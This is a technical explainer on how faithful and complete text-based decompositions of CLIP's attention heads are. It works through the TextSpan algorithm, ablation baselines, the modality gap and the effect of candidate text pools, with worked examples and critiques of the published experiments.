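# How faithful and complete are text-based decompositions of CLIP?

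## CLIP, its attention heads and what a text decomposition claims

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that converts images and text into vectors in a shared space, where a picture and a matching caption lie close together. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The model can sort images into categories that nobody trained it to recognise, and developers have since built it into systems for image search, segmentation and image generation.

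The shared space can also be used to describe parts of the model. Parts of the image encoder add vectors to the image embedding, the final vector that represents the image. Texts have vectors in the same space, so one can search for short texts whose vectors point in directions similar to those a part adds, and treat them as a description of that part. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) applied this idea to attention heads, the units through which a transformer moves information between regions of an image. For one head, the top results from their algorithm, TextSpan, included "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and they labelled the head "Shapes".

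A label like that implies both that some combination of these texts approximates the head's output vectors and that the head supplies the model with information about shape. These two claims need separate tests because texts can match a head's vectors closely without naming what the head does.

### Two encoders and a classifier without training

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. During training both process a batch of image–caption pairs, and the training objective pulls the vectors of each true pair together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. OpenAI used 400 million pairs. Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If $x = M_{\text{image}}(I)$ is the embedding of an image $I$ and $y$ is the embedding of a text, their cosine similarity is

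$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Their lengths have no influence.

CLIP can therefore classify images zero-shot. To sort photographs by dog breed, for example, one puts each breed's name into a template such as "An image of a {class}", encodes the resulting sentences, and assigns each photograph to the breed whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the photograph's embedding. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of images classified correctly, and is usually measured on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object categories.

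This procedure uses only the ranking of the classes. With ten classes, the prediction depends on nine differences between class scores, so at most nine directions of the embedding affect it, and the embedding can change in all other directions without altering any prediction. ImageNet's thousand classes constrain the embedding far more, but accuracy still tests only the part of the embedding used to distinguish the chosen classes.

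### The image embedding as a sum

The decompositions discussed here apply to CLIP models whose image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It also adds a class token, whose final state becomes the image embedding. The tokens then pass through $L$ layers. Each layer has an attention block, which mixes information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that transforms each token separately.

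Neither block overwrites its input. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. The last state of the class token therefore equals its initial state plus everything the blocks have added along the way. A learned matrix $P$ maps this last state into the shared space, and because a matrix acts on each term of a sum separately, Gandelsman and colleagues can write

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P[Z^0]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P[\text{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P[\text{MLP}^l(\hat Z^l)]_{cls}.$$

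Here $Z^l$ is the set of tokens after layer $l$, and $\hat Z^l$ is the set of tokens between that layer's attention block and its MLP. MSA (multi-head self-attention) is the attention block, and the subscript *cls* denotes the class token.

The attention terms split further, because an attention block is itself a sum over heads. Each head takes a weighted average of the tokens and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_{VO}$, its value-output matrix. The head contribution, meaning the vector that head $h$ of layer $l$ adds directly to the image embedding, is

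$$c^{\,l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1},$$

where $z_i^{l-1}$ is the $i$-th of the $N+1$ tokens and $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight on it. This vector lives in the same space as the text embeddings, so its inner product with the embedding of "a photo of a woman" is a meaningful number.

Most of the experiments use ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The model has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Its tokens have 1,024 dimensions and its image embeddings have 768. The papers number the layers from 0 to 23.

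One complication stands between the formula and the real model. Before $P$, the network applies layer normalisation: it subtracts from a vector the mean of its own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$. Dividing by a quantity that depends on the whole vector is not a linear operation, and the sum above would not survive it. Gandelsman and colleagues get round this by recording the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ for each image while the model runs. For that image, normalisation then reduces to a multiplication and a subtraction,

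$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} * x \;-\; \left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They absorb the multiplication into $P$ and divide the remaining offset equally among the attention terms. The sum is now exact for every image, although its scale differs from one image to the next and depends on all components together. The other normalisation layers sit at the inputs of the blocks and need no such treatment, since the decomposition uses only the blocks' outputs.

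In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) analyse a head's weights without running any images through the model, so they have no recorded means or deviations. They fold the learned scale and shift into the neighbouring weight matrices and subtract the mean from the rows or columns of those matrices, which removes the one direction that normalisation would remove anyway.

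### Direct effects and the late attention layers

A component affects the image embedding directly through the term it adds to the sum. It also has an indirect effect, because it changes the input to every later layer and therefore the terms they add. The decomposition attributes this indirect effect to the later layers.

Researchers measure the importance of a direct effect by replacing the term and checking how far zero-shot accuracy falls. Mean-ablation replaces the term with its average over a dataset, so that every image receives the same vector from that component. Zero-ablation replaces it with zero, which removes the average too. A constant vector $v$ in every image embedding adds $\langle v, t_c\rangle$ to the score of class $c$, where $t_c$ is the class's text embedding, and this amount differs between classes. Removing the average can therefore shift all predictions towards some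 classes, separately from any loss of information about individual images. Zero-ablation has the practical advantage of requiring no dataset.

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the terms of all MLP blocks at once with their averages over ImageNet's validation images. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 1.13 percentage points, from 75.25% to 74.12%. The smaller ViT-B/16 lost 3.18 points from 70.22%, and the larger ViT-H/14 lost 1.65 points from 77.95%.

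When Gandelsman and colleagues also mean-ablated what the heads of ViT-L/14 pass from the class token back to itself, accuracy was 73.87%, so nearly everything that matters for classification comes from the image patches through attention. They then mean-ablated the attention terms cumulatively, starting from the first layer. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it dropped steeply. Because of this result, most of the work on text labels concentrates on the 64 heads in those layers (16 per layer).

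The ablation removes only the terms that the MLPs and early layers add directly to the final sum. The late heads still receive input from these layers, so the ablation does not show that the layers do little. A head that adds information about shape may be passing on information computed earlier. Gandelsman and colleagues list the neglect of indirect effects among the limits of their study. A text label can describe what a head adds to the embedding, but not where in the network that information arose.

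### About 64 directions per head

The value-output matrix of a ViT-L/14 head is 1,024 × 1,024, but it is the product of a 1,024 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 1,024 matrix. Its rank, the number of independent directions in its output, therefore cannot exceed 64. These directions span the subspace that contains the head's output. As the Bau Lab notes in an explanation of attention heads, this subspace depends on the weights, not on the particular activations, so a new image only changes where within it the output falls.

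Mapping the output through $P$ cannot add dimensions. A head contribution therefore varies in about 64 of the 768 dimensions of the shared space. (The word "about" covers the head's share of the normalisation offset, which can add one direction. That the four late layers also hold 64 heads is a coincidence.)

Because of this limit, a good fit is weaker evidence for the texts when more of them are used. Any 64 linearly independent vectors in a 64-dimensional subspace can reproduce everything in it, whether they come from relevant sentences, irrelevant sentences or a random number generator. TextSpan projects its candidate texts onto the head's subspace and, at its largest setting, picks 60 of them, giving 60 independent directions that cover nearly the whole subspace whatever the texts mean. A close fit with five texts would be much stronger evidence.

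### Span, projection and explained variance

The span of a set of texts $\mathcal T$ is the set of all weighted sums of their embeddings. The weights can be negative, which makes the sums hard to interpret, since a negative amount of "a helmet" has no obvious meaning. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) rule out negative weights for this reason when they rebuild image embeddings from a few words in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*.

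The projection of a vector $v$ onto the span is the vector in the span that lies closest to $v$. If the text embeddings are linearly independent and form the columns of a matrix $A$, then

$$\text{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(v) = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v .$$

This kind of projection is one form of text-spanned approximation, which replaces the original vector with one built only from text embeddings. The difference $v - \text{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(v)$ is called the residual and is unrelated to the residual stream.

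For example, if $v = (3,4)$ and a single text has the direction $(1,0)$, the projection of $v$ onto the text is $(3,0)$ and the residual is $(0,4)$. The projection captures 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length of $v$, and its cosine similarity with $v$ is 0.6. For every projection of this kind, the captured share of the squared length equals the squared cosine. A cosine similarity of 0.9 can therefore be misleading, because 19% of the squared length still lies outside the texts.

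For a head, the interest lies in many images at once. Given its contributions $c_1,\dots,c_K$ on $K$ images and their average $c_{\text{avg}}$, Gandelsman and colleagues define the variance that a set of texts explains as

$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\text{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}})\right\|^2 .$$

Dividing by the same expression without the projection gives a share between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts $c_{\text{avg}}$, so it excludes whatever the head adds equally to all images.

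### The modality gap

The shared space is less shared than its name suggests. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions, and they named this the modality gap. Each kind forms a narrow cone. Across 5,000 final-layer vectors from CLIP's image transformer the average cosine similarity between two images was 0.47, and for captions in the text transformer it was 0.51, whereas unrelated random directions in such a large space would give values near 0. They measured the gap as the difference between the two means,

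$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i ,$$

with image embeddings $x_i$ and text embeddings $t_i$ scaled to length 1. Its length in CLIP was 0.82. The gap exists before any training, since two encoders with different random weights start out in different cones, and contrastive training then preserves it.

An image embedding thus contains a sizeable component that all images share and that texts share to a lesser degree, which makes the embedding hard to build from texts. The usual remedy is to subtract each modality's mean. Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image embedding from the image vector and the average vocabulary embedding from every word vector, then rescale all of them to length 1. They decompose the centred image vector into centred word vectors, then add the image mean to the result and rescale again to return to the original space. Gentile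 and colleagues follow the same procedure for the directions they extract from a head's weights. Adding the mean back usually raises the cosine similarity between the original and its approximation, because both then contain the mean, so it matters whether a study computes the similarity before or after this step.

Subtracting the means does not remove the whole gap between image and caption embeddings. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, shifted both sets so that their means matched, then measured how far each image and each caption lay from its tenth-nearest image. The two distributions of distances remained well apart. The difference in means accounts for most of the gap, and information specific to one modality accounts for the rest.

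Centring also changes what the model predicts. Before rescaling, subtracting the mean image embedding lowers each class's score by its average over all images. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found that centring both modalities changes the original model's zero-shot accuracy, and that the change depends on the dataset. They also moved images and texts towards each other step by step. Accuracy rose slightly and then fell, and at the strength that makes the two means coincide, predictions concentrated on a few classes. If a study leaves its vectors centred, the fair comparison for its text-built vectors is the original model with the same centring, because otherwise a gain or loss in accuracy may come from the centring rather than the texts.

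### Faithfulness, completeness and how to measure them

Faithfulness here means how closely the model's behaviour with a text-spanned approximation matches its original behaviour, and how well the labels track what the component does. Completeness is the share of the original vector, or of its variance, that the approximation accounts for. A decomposition can do well on one and poorly on the other. If 64 random directions inside a head's subspace replace its texts, the approximation is complete and the model's behaviour is intact, but there are no labels. Conversely, the sparse word decompositions of Bhalla and colleagues preserve much of the zero-shot accuracy although their cosine similarity with the original embeddings stays low.

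Three measures recur in the literature, and each needs a reference point to be interpretable. One is accuracy retained, the zero-shot accuracy after text-built vectors replace the originals. Its natural floor is the accuracy with the component ablated. Mean-ablating every MLP term in ViT-L/14 lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, so a text-based replacement of those terms that lowered it by the same amount would be no better than ablation. Gentile and colleagues provide such a floor by plotting accuracy with every head of the last layer set to zero.

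Cosine similarity compares the approximation with the entire original vector, including directions that no classification task uses. Its baseline is also not zero. If two arbitrary images have an uncentred similarity near 0.5, an approximation could score 0.5 without capturing anything specific to its image. Explained variance avoids this by subtracting the mean first, but it weights directions by their variance, and a direction with little variance may still distinguish two similar classes.

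With these measures, the question of how good a text decomposition is breaks up into several that one can test separately:

- Does the model still classify images correctly once text-built vectors replace the originals?
- How much of the geometry of the embeddings survives the replacement?
- How far does the result depend on the text pool, the fixed list of candidate texts from which the method chooses?
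- Would quite different texts have fitted equally well?
- Does the residual contain noise, or visual information for which the pool has no words?
- When researchers remove a labelled head, does the model's behaviour change in the way the label predicts?

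## Replacing each head's output by its text projection

Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 still classifies images correctly after replacing its heads' outputs with vectors built from text. They used TextSpan to choose up to 60 short descriptions for each of the 64 heads in the last four layers. They then replaced every head contribution with its projection onto the descriptions chosen for that head and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 72.77% with 60 descriptions per head, compared with 75.25% for the unaltered model.

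The strength of this result as evidence for the descriptions depends on how TextSpan chooses them and on how poorly it could choose 60 directions and still get a good fit.

### How TextSpan chooses its texts

TextSpan works on one head at a time. It takes a matrix $C$, where each row is the head's contribution for one image, a matrix $R$ with one row per candidate text, and the number $m$ of texts to choose. In the main experiment, the candidate texts are 3,498 sentences that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote as general descriptions of images.

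The aim is to find the $m$ texts that explain the most variance. Trying every combination is out of the question, since there are nearly $10^{29}$ ways to choose even ten sentences from 3,498. Principal component analysis (PCA) computes the best $m$ directions exactly, but it is free to use any direction at all, and most directions have no sentence attached. TextSpan therefore chooses greedily, one text at a time:

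1. Project every text embedding onto the span of the head's outputs, which has about 64 dimensions.
2. Take the dot product of each projected text with each output. This gives every text a list of $K$ numbers, one per image.
3. Choose the text whose numbers have the highest variance.
4. Remove that text's direction from all outputs and from all other texts.
5. Return to step 2 until there are $m$ texts.

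If $r^*$ is the winning row of $R$, the removal in step 4 turns each output $c_k$ and each text $r_j$ into

$$c_k - \frac{\langle c_k, r^*\rangle}{\|r^*\|^2}\,r^*, \qquad r_j - \frac{\langle r_j, r^*\rangle}{\|r^*\|^2}\,r^* .$$

The algorithm adds up the parts it removes from each output. After $m$ rounds, their sum is the text-spanned approximation of that output, and what remains of $c_k$ is the residual.

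Projecting the texts in step 1 and clearing them in step 4 affect the direction that the algorithm removes, and so the approximation it builds, but neither changes the texts' scores in the round that follows. Projection leaves the scores unchanged because the outputs lie inside the head's space, so their dot product with the part of a text outside it is zero. Clearing leaves them unchanged because the outputs no longer contain the removed direction. In each round, the algorithm therefore picks the text whose original embedding has the most variable dot product with what is left of the outputs. This places TextSpan among the greedy pursuit algorithms, which have long been used in signal processing.

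*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applies TextSpan to the heads of several CLIP models and, like Gandelsman and colleagues, calls the winning row the first principal component. The term is loose because a principal component is the best of all possible directions, whereas the winning text is only the best in the pool, and by a slightly different criterion.

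### A run by hand

Suppose a head has only two output dimensions and four images, with contributions $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Their average is zero and their total variance is $(9+9+1+1)/4 = 5$. The pool has three texts, $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0.8,0.6)$ and $c=(0,1)$, all of length 1. The first round gives these scores:

| Text | Dot products with the four outputs | Variance | Share of total variance |
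|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3, −3, 0, 0 | 4.50 | 90% |
| $b$ | 2.4, −2.4, 0.6, −0.6 | 3.06 | 61% |
| $c$ | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.50 | 10% |

TextSpan picks $a$ and removes the horizontal direction. The outputs become $(0,0)$, $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the remaining texts become $b=(0,0.6)$ and $c=(0,1)$. Their scores are now 0.18 and 0.50, so TextSpan picks $c$ second, and $a$ and $c$ together explain all of the variance.

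After the first round, $b$ and $c$ point in the same direction. If the pool had lacked $c$, TextSpan would have picked $b$ and still explained 100%. This second label would have had a cosine of 0.8 to $a$ but only 0.6 to the vertical direction it labels. A reader who saw the labels "$a$, $b$" could reasonably conclude that the head varies along two similar properties, when its two directions are at right angles.

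The example also shows how the score differs from explained variance. For a leftover text $r_j$ with direction $\hat r_j$,

$$\operatorname{Var}_k\langle c_k, r_j\rangle = \|r_j\|^2\,\operatorname{Var}_k\langle c_k, \hat r_j\rangle .$$

The second factor is the additional variance the text would explain, which TextSpan multiplies by the squared length of what remains of the text. Suppose the pool held only $a$ and $c$, and most of $a$ lay outside the head's space, leaving a projection of $(0.3, 0)$. The score of $a$ would fall to 0.405, below the 0.50 of $c$. TextSpan would pick $c$ first, although $c$ explains only 10% of the variance and the direction of $a$ explains 90%.

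This preference is defensible because a text that lies mostly outside the head's space is a poor name for anything inside it, and the factor $\|r_j\|^2$ penalizes such texts. But it also means that TextSpan greedily approximates a somewhat different goal from the stated one, and that a head's labels are not strictly ordered by explained variance.

### How far a projected text lies from its sentence

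After TextSpan chooses a text, the length of the text's projection onto the head's space no longer matters, because the removal formula divides by $\|r^*\|^2$. A text with only a small component in that space can therefore account for as much of the output as one that lies entirely within it.

If a head's outputs lie in the horizontal plane of a three-dimensional space, a text with the embedding $(0.3, 0, 0.954)$ has the projection $(0.3, 0, 0)$ onto that plane, which points along the first axis. If the head outputs $(2, 0, 0)$, the direction of the projected text reproduces this output exactly. The original embedding would capture only 9% of the output's squared length, because the cosine between them is 0.3.

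An unrelated text should have a cosine of about 0.3 with its projection. A random direction in 768 dimensions has on average 64/768, or about 8%, of its squared length inside a given 64-dimensional subspace, so the angle between it and its projection is about 73°. The texts TextSpan selects should lie closer to their projections, because its score favours closer texts, but Gandelsman and colleagues do not report how much closer.

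The angle between a text's embedding and the direction it labels tends to widen as the list grows, because the algorithm has already removed the earlier directions from every text. Before the sixtieth pick, it has removed 59 of the roughly 64 dimensions. A random text would then retain 5/768 of its squared length, less than 1%, and the direction it labels would be about 85° away from its embedding. Real texts are not random, so these figures are only a reference point. But the fiftieth label on a list is probably a much weaker description of its direction than the fifth is, in addition to explaining less variance.

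The paper's prose defines explained variance using the span of the original text embeddings, but its pseudocode builds the approximation from the projected texts. The difference is large for a head that occupies 64 of 768 dimensions. Sixty unrelated texts in their original form would capture about 60/768, or 8%, of the squared length of an arbitrary head output, while the same texts after projection would capture nearly all of it. The pseudocode's version fits the paper's conclusion that each head output can be approximated in a 60-dimensional subspace, and the rest of this section assumes it.

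Strictly, the label "An isosceles triangle" refers only to the part of that sentence's embedding that this head can write. Two sentences with quite different meanings can share the same part. Reporting the length $\|r^*\|$ beside each label would show when this is a risk and would take almost no extra computation.

Text embeddings also lie in a narrow cone, so they share a large common component. The pseudocode does not subtract the average text embedding. If a head's output varies along the common component, that component contributes to every sentence's score, and the first sentence may be picked partly for a property that all the sentences share. After that pick, much of the common component is gone from the remaining texts, so later picks depend more on how the sentences differ.

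### The head's average output

The definition of explained variance subtracts a head's average contribution, while the pseudocode starts from the raw contributions. For the choice of texts this makes almost no difference. Adding the same vector to every output shifts all the dot products of a text by the same amount, and variance ignores such a shift. (A raw average can add one dimension to the span in step 1.)

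The approximation depends on whether the algorithm subtracts the average before projecting. Suppose we add the constant $(0,2)$ to the four outputs of the worked example, which gives $(3,2)$, $(-3,2)$, $(0,3)$ and $(0,1)$. TextSpan still picks $a$ first, and $a$ still explains 90% of the variance. If the algorithm projects the raw outputs onto $a$, the approximations are $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0,0)$, which lose the constant, and the average squared error is 4.5. If the algorithm instead subtracts the average, projects, and adds the average back, the approximations are $(3,2)$, $(-3,2)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,2)$, and the error is 0.5.

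In the replacement test, the formula projects each head's whole contribution, including its average. With 60 texts, little of the average should be lost, because 60 of the head's 64 dimensions retain about 94% of the squared length of an average that points in an arbitrary direction within the head's space. Ten texts retain only about 16%. Losing the average shifts the class scores in the same way for every image, as zero-ablation does. Low accuracy with few texts could therefore come from missing information about the individual image or from a missing constant, and the constant can be restored without any texts.

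### What the replacement cost

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 64 late heads of ViT-L/14 with their text projections at once. They mean-ablated the other terms in the sum, which are the MLP terms and the attention terms of the first 20 layers. They ran the test with 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 texts per head.

In this test, all information about an individual image passes through the text projections. With no texts, every image would have the same embedding and the model would assign them all to a single class, giving an accuracy of 0.1%. The 72.77% accuracy therefore comes from the 64 approximations together, and could not come from parts of the network that the researchers left unchanged.

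The full loss is 2.48 percentage points, or 1,240 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Mean-ablating the MLP terms accounts for 1.13 points, which would be lost even if the text projections were perfect. The remaining 1.35 points come from ablating the early attention layers and from the text projection. The early layers' share is small, but Gandelsman and colleagues show it only in a plot. The text projection probably accounts for somewhat under 1.35 points.

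| Condition (ViT-L/14) | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 75.25% |
| MLP terms mean-ablated | 74.12% |
| MLP terms and early attention mean-ablated, late heads intact | no figure given |
| As above, late heads projected onto 60 texts each | 72.77% |

The subtraction is rough because ablation losses do not simply add up. In the same model, removing what the heads pass from the class token back to itself lowers accuracy by 0.87 points. Removing the MLP terms as well brings the loss to 1.38 points, less than the 2.00 points that the two separate losses add up to. A further ablation can even raise accuracy. In the smaller ViT-B/16, accuracy was 67.04% with the MLP terms ablated and 67.32% with the class-token terms ablated too. The accuracy of ViT-L/14 with only its late heads intact could therefore be slightly above 74.12%, in which case replacing the heads' outputs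 with their text projections would lower accuracy by slightly more than 1.35 points. That missing accuracy figure is the proper reference for the test because a perfect approximation of the heads would reach it.

The text projections preserve about 98% of the 74.12% accuracy. By this measure, the approximation with 60 texts per head is faithful. The remaining doubt is how much of the preserved accuracy is due to the texts.

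### Sixty texts in a space of about 64 dimensions

With 64 independent texts per head, the test could hardly fail, because the texts would span the head's output space regardless of their content. Projection would then leave each head's output unchanged, so accuracy would equal that of the ablated model with its late heads untouched. With 60 texts, the test is four directions short of spanning that space.

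The test gets easier as $m$ grows, because a randomly oriented $m$-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space captures on average $m/64$ of the variance, regardless of how that variance is spread over the directions.

| Texts per head | Directions left out | Variance captured by a random subspace of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 | 16% |
| 20 | 44 | 31% |
| 30 | 34 | 47% |
| 40 | 24 | 63% |
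| 50 | 14 | 78% |
| 60 | 4 | 94% |

Meaningless candidates can do even better than these figures, because TextSpan picks the best from thousands. A single random direction in 64 dimensions has an expected squared cosine of 1/64, or 1.6%, with the head's leading principal component. The closest of 3,498 random directions typically reaches a cosine of about 0.44, or a squared cosine of about 19%. A fair comparison therefore has to give the algorithm an equally large pool of meaningless vectors to choose from. Gandelsman and colleagues tested such a pool and a pool of common English words, and the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than either at every $m$. This is better evidence for the sentences than the 72.77% itself, though its strength depends on how much higher the accuracy was.

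The experiment is most informative at 10 or 20 texts per head, where the texts must span the few directions that matter and a poor pool cannot compensate with extra dimensions. Gandelsman and colleagues plot these accuracies but give a number only for 60 texts. They report that a pool about eight times larger, with sentences written for ImageNet's classes, reaches higher accuracy with few texts per head and roughly the same accuracy at 60. Since two rather different pools give similar results at 60, the number of directions is a likelier explanation for the accuracy there than the content of the texts.

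Independent evidence gives a reason to care about results with few texts. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment* (2024) examines the parts that add vectors to the residual stream in several vision transformers, including several versions of CLIP, and finds that their outputs lie in low-dimensional regions. Any specialised role a part has can be traced to a few principal components. If this holds for the late heads of ViT-L/14, only a few directions are worth labelling, and most of the 60 texts describe minor variation around them.

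The same finding makes good results at small $m$ easier to achieve. If most of a head's variance lies in five directions, any method that finds those five will do well, even if it doesn't use text. No set of $m$ texts can explain more variance than the first $m$ principal components. Suppose ten texts preserved 60% accuracy. This would be impressive if ten principal components preserved 62%, but much less so if they preserved 73%. Accuracy does not follow variance exactly, so principal components would not set a strict upper limit on accuracy, but comparing the texts with them would separate the effect of the head's low dimensionality from the quality of the texts. Gandelsman and colleagues compare their sentences with random vectors and common words, but not with principal components.

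The number of texts also affects how to interpret the published labels. The roles "Shapes", "Counting" and "Colors" come from the descriptions at the top of each head's list, and the paper prints only the first five. Because TextSpan is greedy, these five are the same whether it goes on to choose ten texts or 60. But the 72.77% accuracy was measured with all 60, including the 55 that the paper doesn't print. The accuracy with only the first five is unknown, and the closest test used ten.

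The full setting uses 60 texts for each of the 64 heads. That makes 3,840 choices from a pool of 3,498 sentences, so some sentences must be assigned to more than one head. Even among the first five texts, "An image with dogs" appears for at least four heads. Describing an image at this setting takes 3,840 coefficients, five times as many as the 768 numbers in its original embedding, which is too many for a person to read as an explanation of the image. Ten texts per head would still require 640 coefficients.

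### What ImageNet accuracy leaves untested

The test replaces 64 heads together and scores only their sum, so a good score does not imply that the texts fit each head well. Errors in different heads can cancel out, and some heads may matter little for the task. For example, head 10 in layer 23, which Gandelsman and colleagues label "Counting", has top texts such as "Image with six subjects". ImageNet's classes are kinds of object, and counting the objects in a photograph seldom helps to tell them apart. If the texts missed most of what this head adds, ImageNet accuracy might barely drop. A task that requires counting would test this head's texts better.

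Accuracy also shows only the net effect of the replacement, which can turn correct predictions into wrong ones and wrong ones into correct ones. At least 2.48% of predictions must have changed. Both versions of the model must be right on at least 48% of the images, so up to 52% of predictions could have changed. The true figure is surely much nearer the lower end, but it cannot be determined from accuracy alone. A more direct measure of faithfulness would be the share of images on which the original and altered models agree, including those that both get wrong in the same way.

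Another concern is that the researchers may have tested the approximation on the same images they used to build it. The averages for the ablation come from ImageNet's validation set, which they also used to measure accuracy. The description of TextSpan mentions only $K$ input images, without naming their source. If these were also validation images, the result would be somewhat optimistic, though probably not by much. TextSpan uses no class labels, and it estimates variances in a space of about 64 dimensions. Such estimates are stable with tens of thousands of images, so TextSpan should choose nearly the same text descriptions from a second sample of ImageNet photographs.

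A change of domain is more likely to matter. TextSpan ranks directions by how much they vary over the images it is given, so the texts would leave out a direction that hardly varies across ImageNet, even though it may be important for satellite pictures or medical scans. Sixty texts leave out little, but a list of ten fitted to ImageNet could fail on such images without lowering the ImageNet score. The published replacement test covers one dataset and one model.

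Besides testing accuracy, Gandelsman and colleagues checked individual labels visually. For each head and text they examined, they retrieved the images whose head contributions have the largest dot product with the text embedding. They did this for the top text of selected heads and for three randomly chosen late heads, where they showed three ImageNet images for each of the first ten texts. They report that in most cases the images have the property the text describes. They also mapped which regions of an image contribute to a text's direction. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the strongest text for head 13 of layer 22 was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the contributing patches were those that show the tower.

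These checks test whether a single text corresponds to something visible, which accuracy does not measure. Choosing the heads at random guards against showing only the successes. But the checks cover only three of the 64 heads, the matches are judged by eye, and the images shown are the extreme cases out of 50,000. A text could fit the top three images and have little to do with how the head's output varies over the rest.

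The retrieval also lacks a comparison with other heads. CLIP's training aligns whole image embeddings with captions, so ranking images by their full embeddings against the text "An isosceles triangle" should retrieve images of triangles without isolating any head. Several heads may contribute to that ranking, and each might retrieve triangles when tested alone. To show that a text describes one head in particular, one would have to run the same query on the other 63 and find that they do worse.

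## Changing the pool of candidate texts

TextSpan can only return texts from its candidate pool. If its labels reflect what the heads do, a different but equally sensible pool should yield labels with similar meanings. Labels that mainly reflect the pool will change with it, even where the fit stays good. Researchers have tried pools of 79 to 1.35 million entries, mostly to compare how well the texts fit and only occasionally to compare the labels.

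### How the 3,498 sentences came about

Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT to imagine explaining a photograph through short, generic characteristics and to cover as many categories as possible. Their prompt contained six sample phrases, including "Wildlife in their natural habitat" and "An image with cold green tones". They then asked for more examples of specific patterns they had found in the first result, such as colours and letters. They do not say whether this result was ChatGPT's first list or the labels TextSpan had chosen from it. If it was the labels, the process would be more circular, because the pool would contain extra sentences for roles that the algorithm had already suggested.

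Both sample phrases quoted above, which the researchers wrote themselves before the algorithm ran, appear among the top five published labels of a head. "Colors" and "Letters" are also two of the nine roles in the paper's main table of heads.

Adding sentences about a property to the pool makes heads look more specialised in it. TextSpan removes a direction after each pick, so if a head's output varies along several colour directions, each one needs a separate colour sentence. If the pool had only one, TextSpan would match the other colour directions to the closest remaining sentences, perhaps about a sunset, a snowy field and an old photograph, and the head would seem to have a mixed role. With thirty colour sentences, all of the head's top five labels can be colours. How clear a head's role looks may therefore depend partly on how many sentences in the pool describe its property.

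But the extra sentences alone cannot produce a colour head, because all 64 heads drew on the same pool and most did not end up with colours. The differences between heads are therefore evidence about the model. Comparisons between properties are less reliable. If the pool has many sentences about colour and few about materials, we cannot tell from the labels which property occupies more heads.

Place names raise the same problem. About a quarter of the 80 labels printed for layer 21 refer to a particular country, city or region. Some belong to heads with five such labels, but others are the only place label on their head's list. Head 7, for instance, has "A pin", "A thimble", "A bookmark", "Picture taken in Rwanda" and "A pen". The Rwanda label would need an explanation if place sentences made up 2% of the pool, but not if they made up a quarter, since random picking would then put about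 one on every list of five. Gandelsman and colleagues do not report how many sentences the pool has for each pattern.

### Common words and class descriptions

To find out how much the sentences matter, Gandelsman and colleagues gave TextSpan three other pools and repeated the replacement test on ImageNet.

| Pool | Entries | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| General sentences | 3,498 | ChatGPT, with extra examples of some patterns |
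| Common words | 3,498 | Most frequent English words in Google's Trillion Word Corpus |
| Random vectors | 3,498 | Draws from a Gaussian distribution, with no text behind them |
| Class-specific sentences | 28,767 | ChatGPT, asked for 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class |

The general sentences beat the common words at every setting, but the two pools differ in several ways. A list of frequent English words starts with "the" and "of", which describe nothing visible, so the word pool has fewer useful candidates than entries. Its entries are also single words, while the other pool has phrases such as "Image with six subjects" that resemble the captions CLIP was trained on. The result therefore supports using image descriptions over words that weren't chosen for images, but it does not show that these 3,498 descriptions in particular are the right ones.

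Texts from a language model also do not always give better results. Bhalla and colleagues built a vocabulary from frequent phrases in image captions. When they replaced it with a list of concepts generated by a language model for earlier interpretability work, both zero-shot accuracy and cosine similarity fell markedly on CIFAR100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The ablation does not show whether the caption vocabulary did better because of its source or its size.

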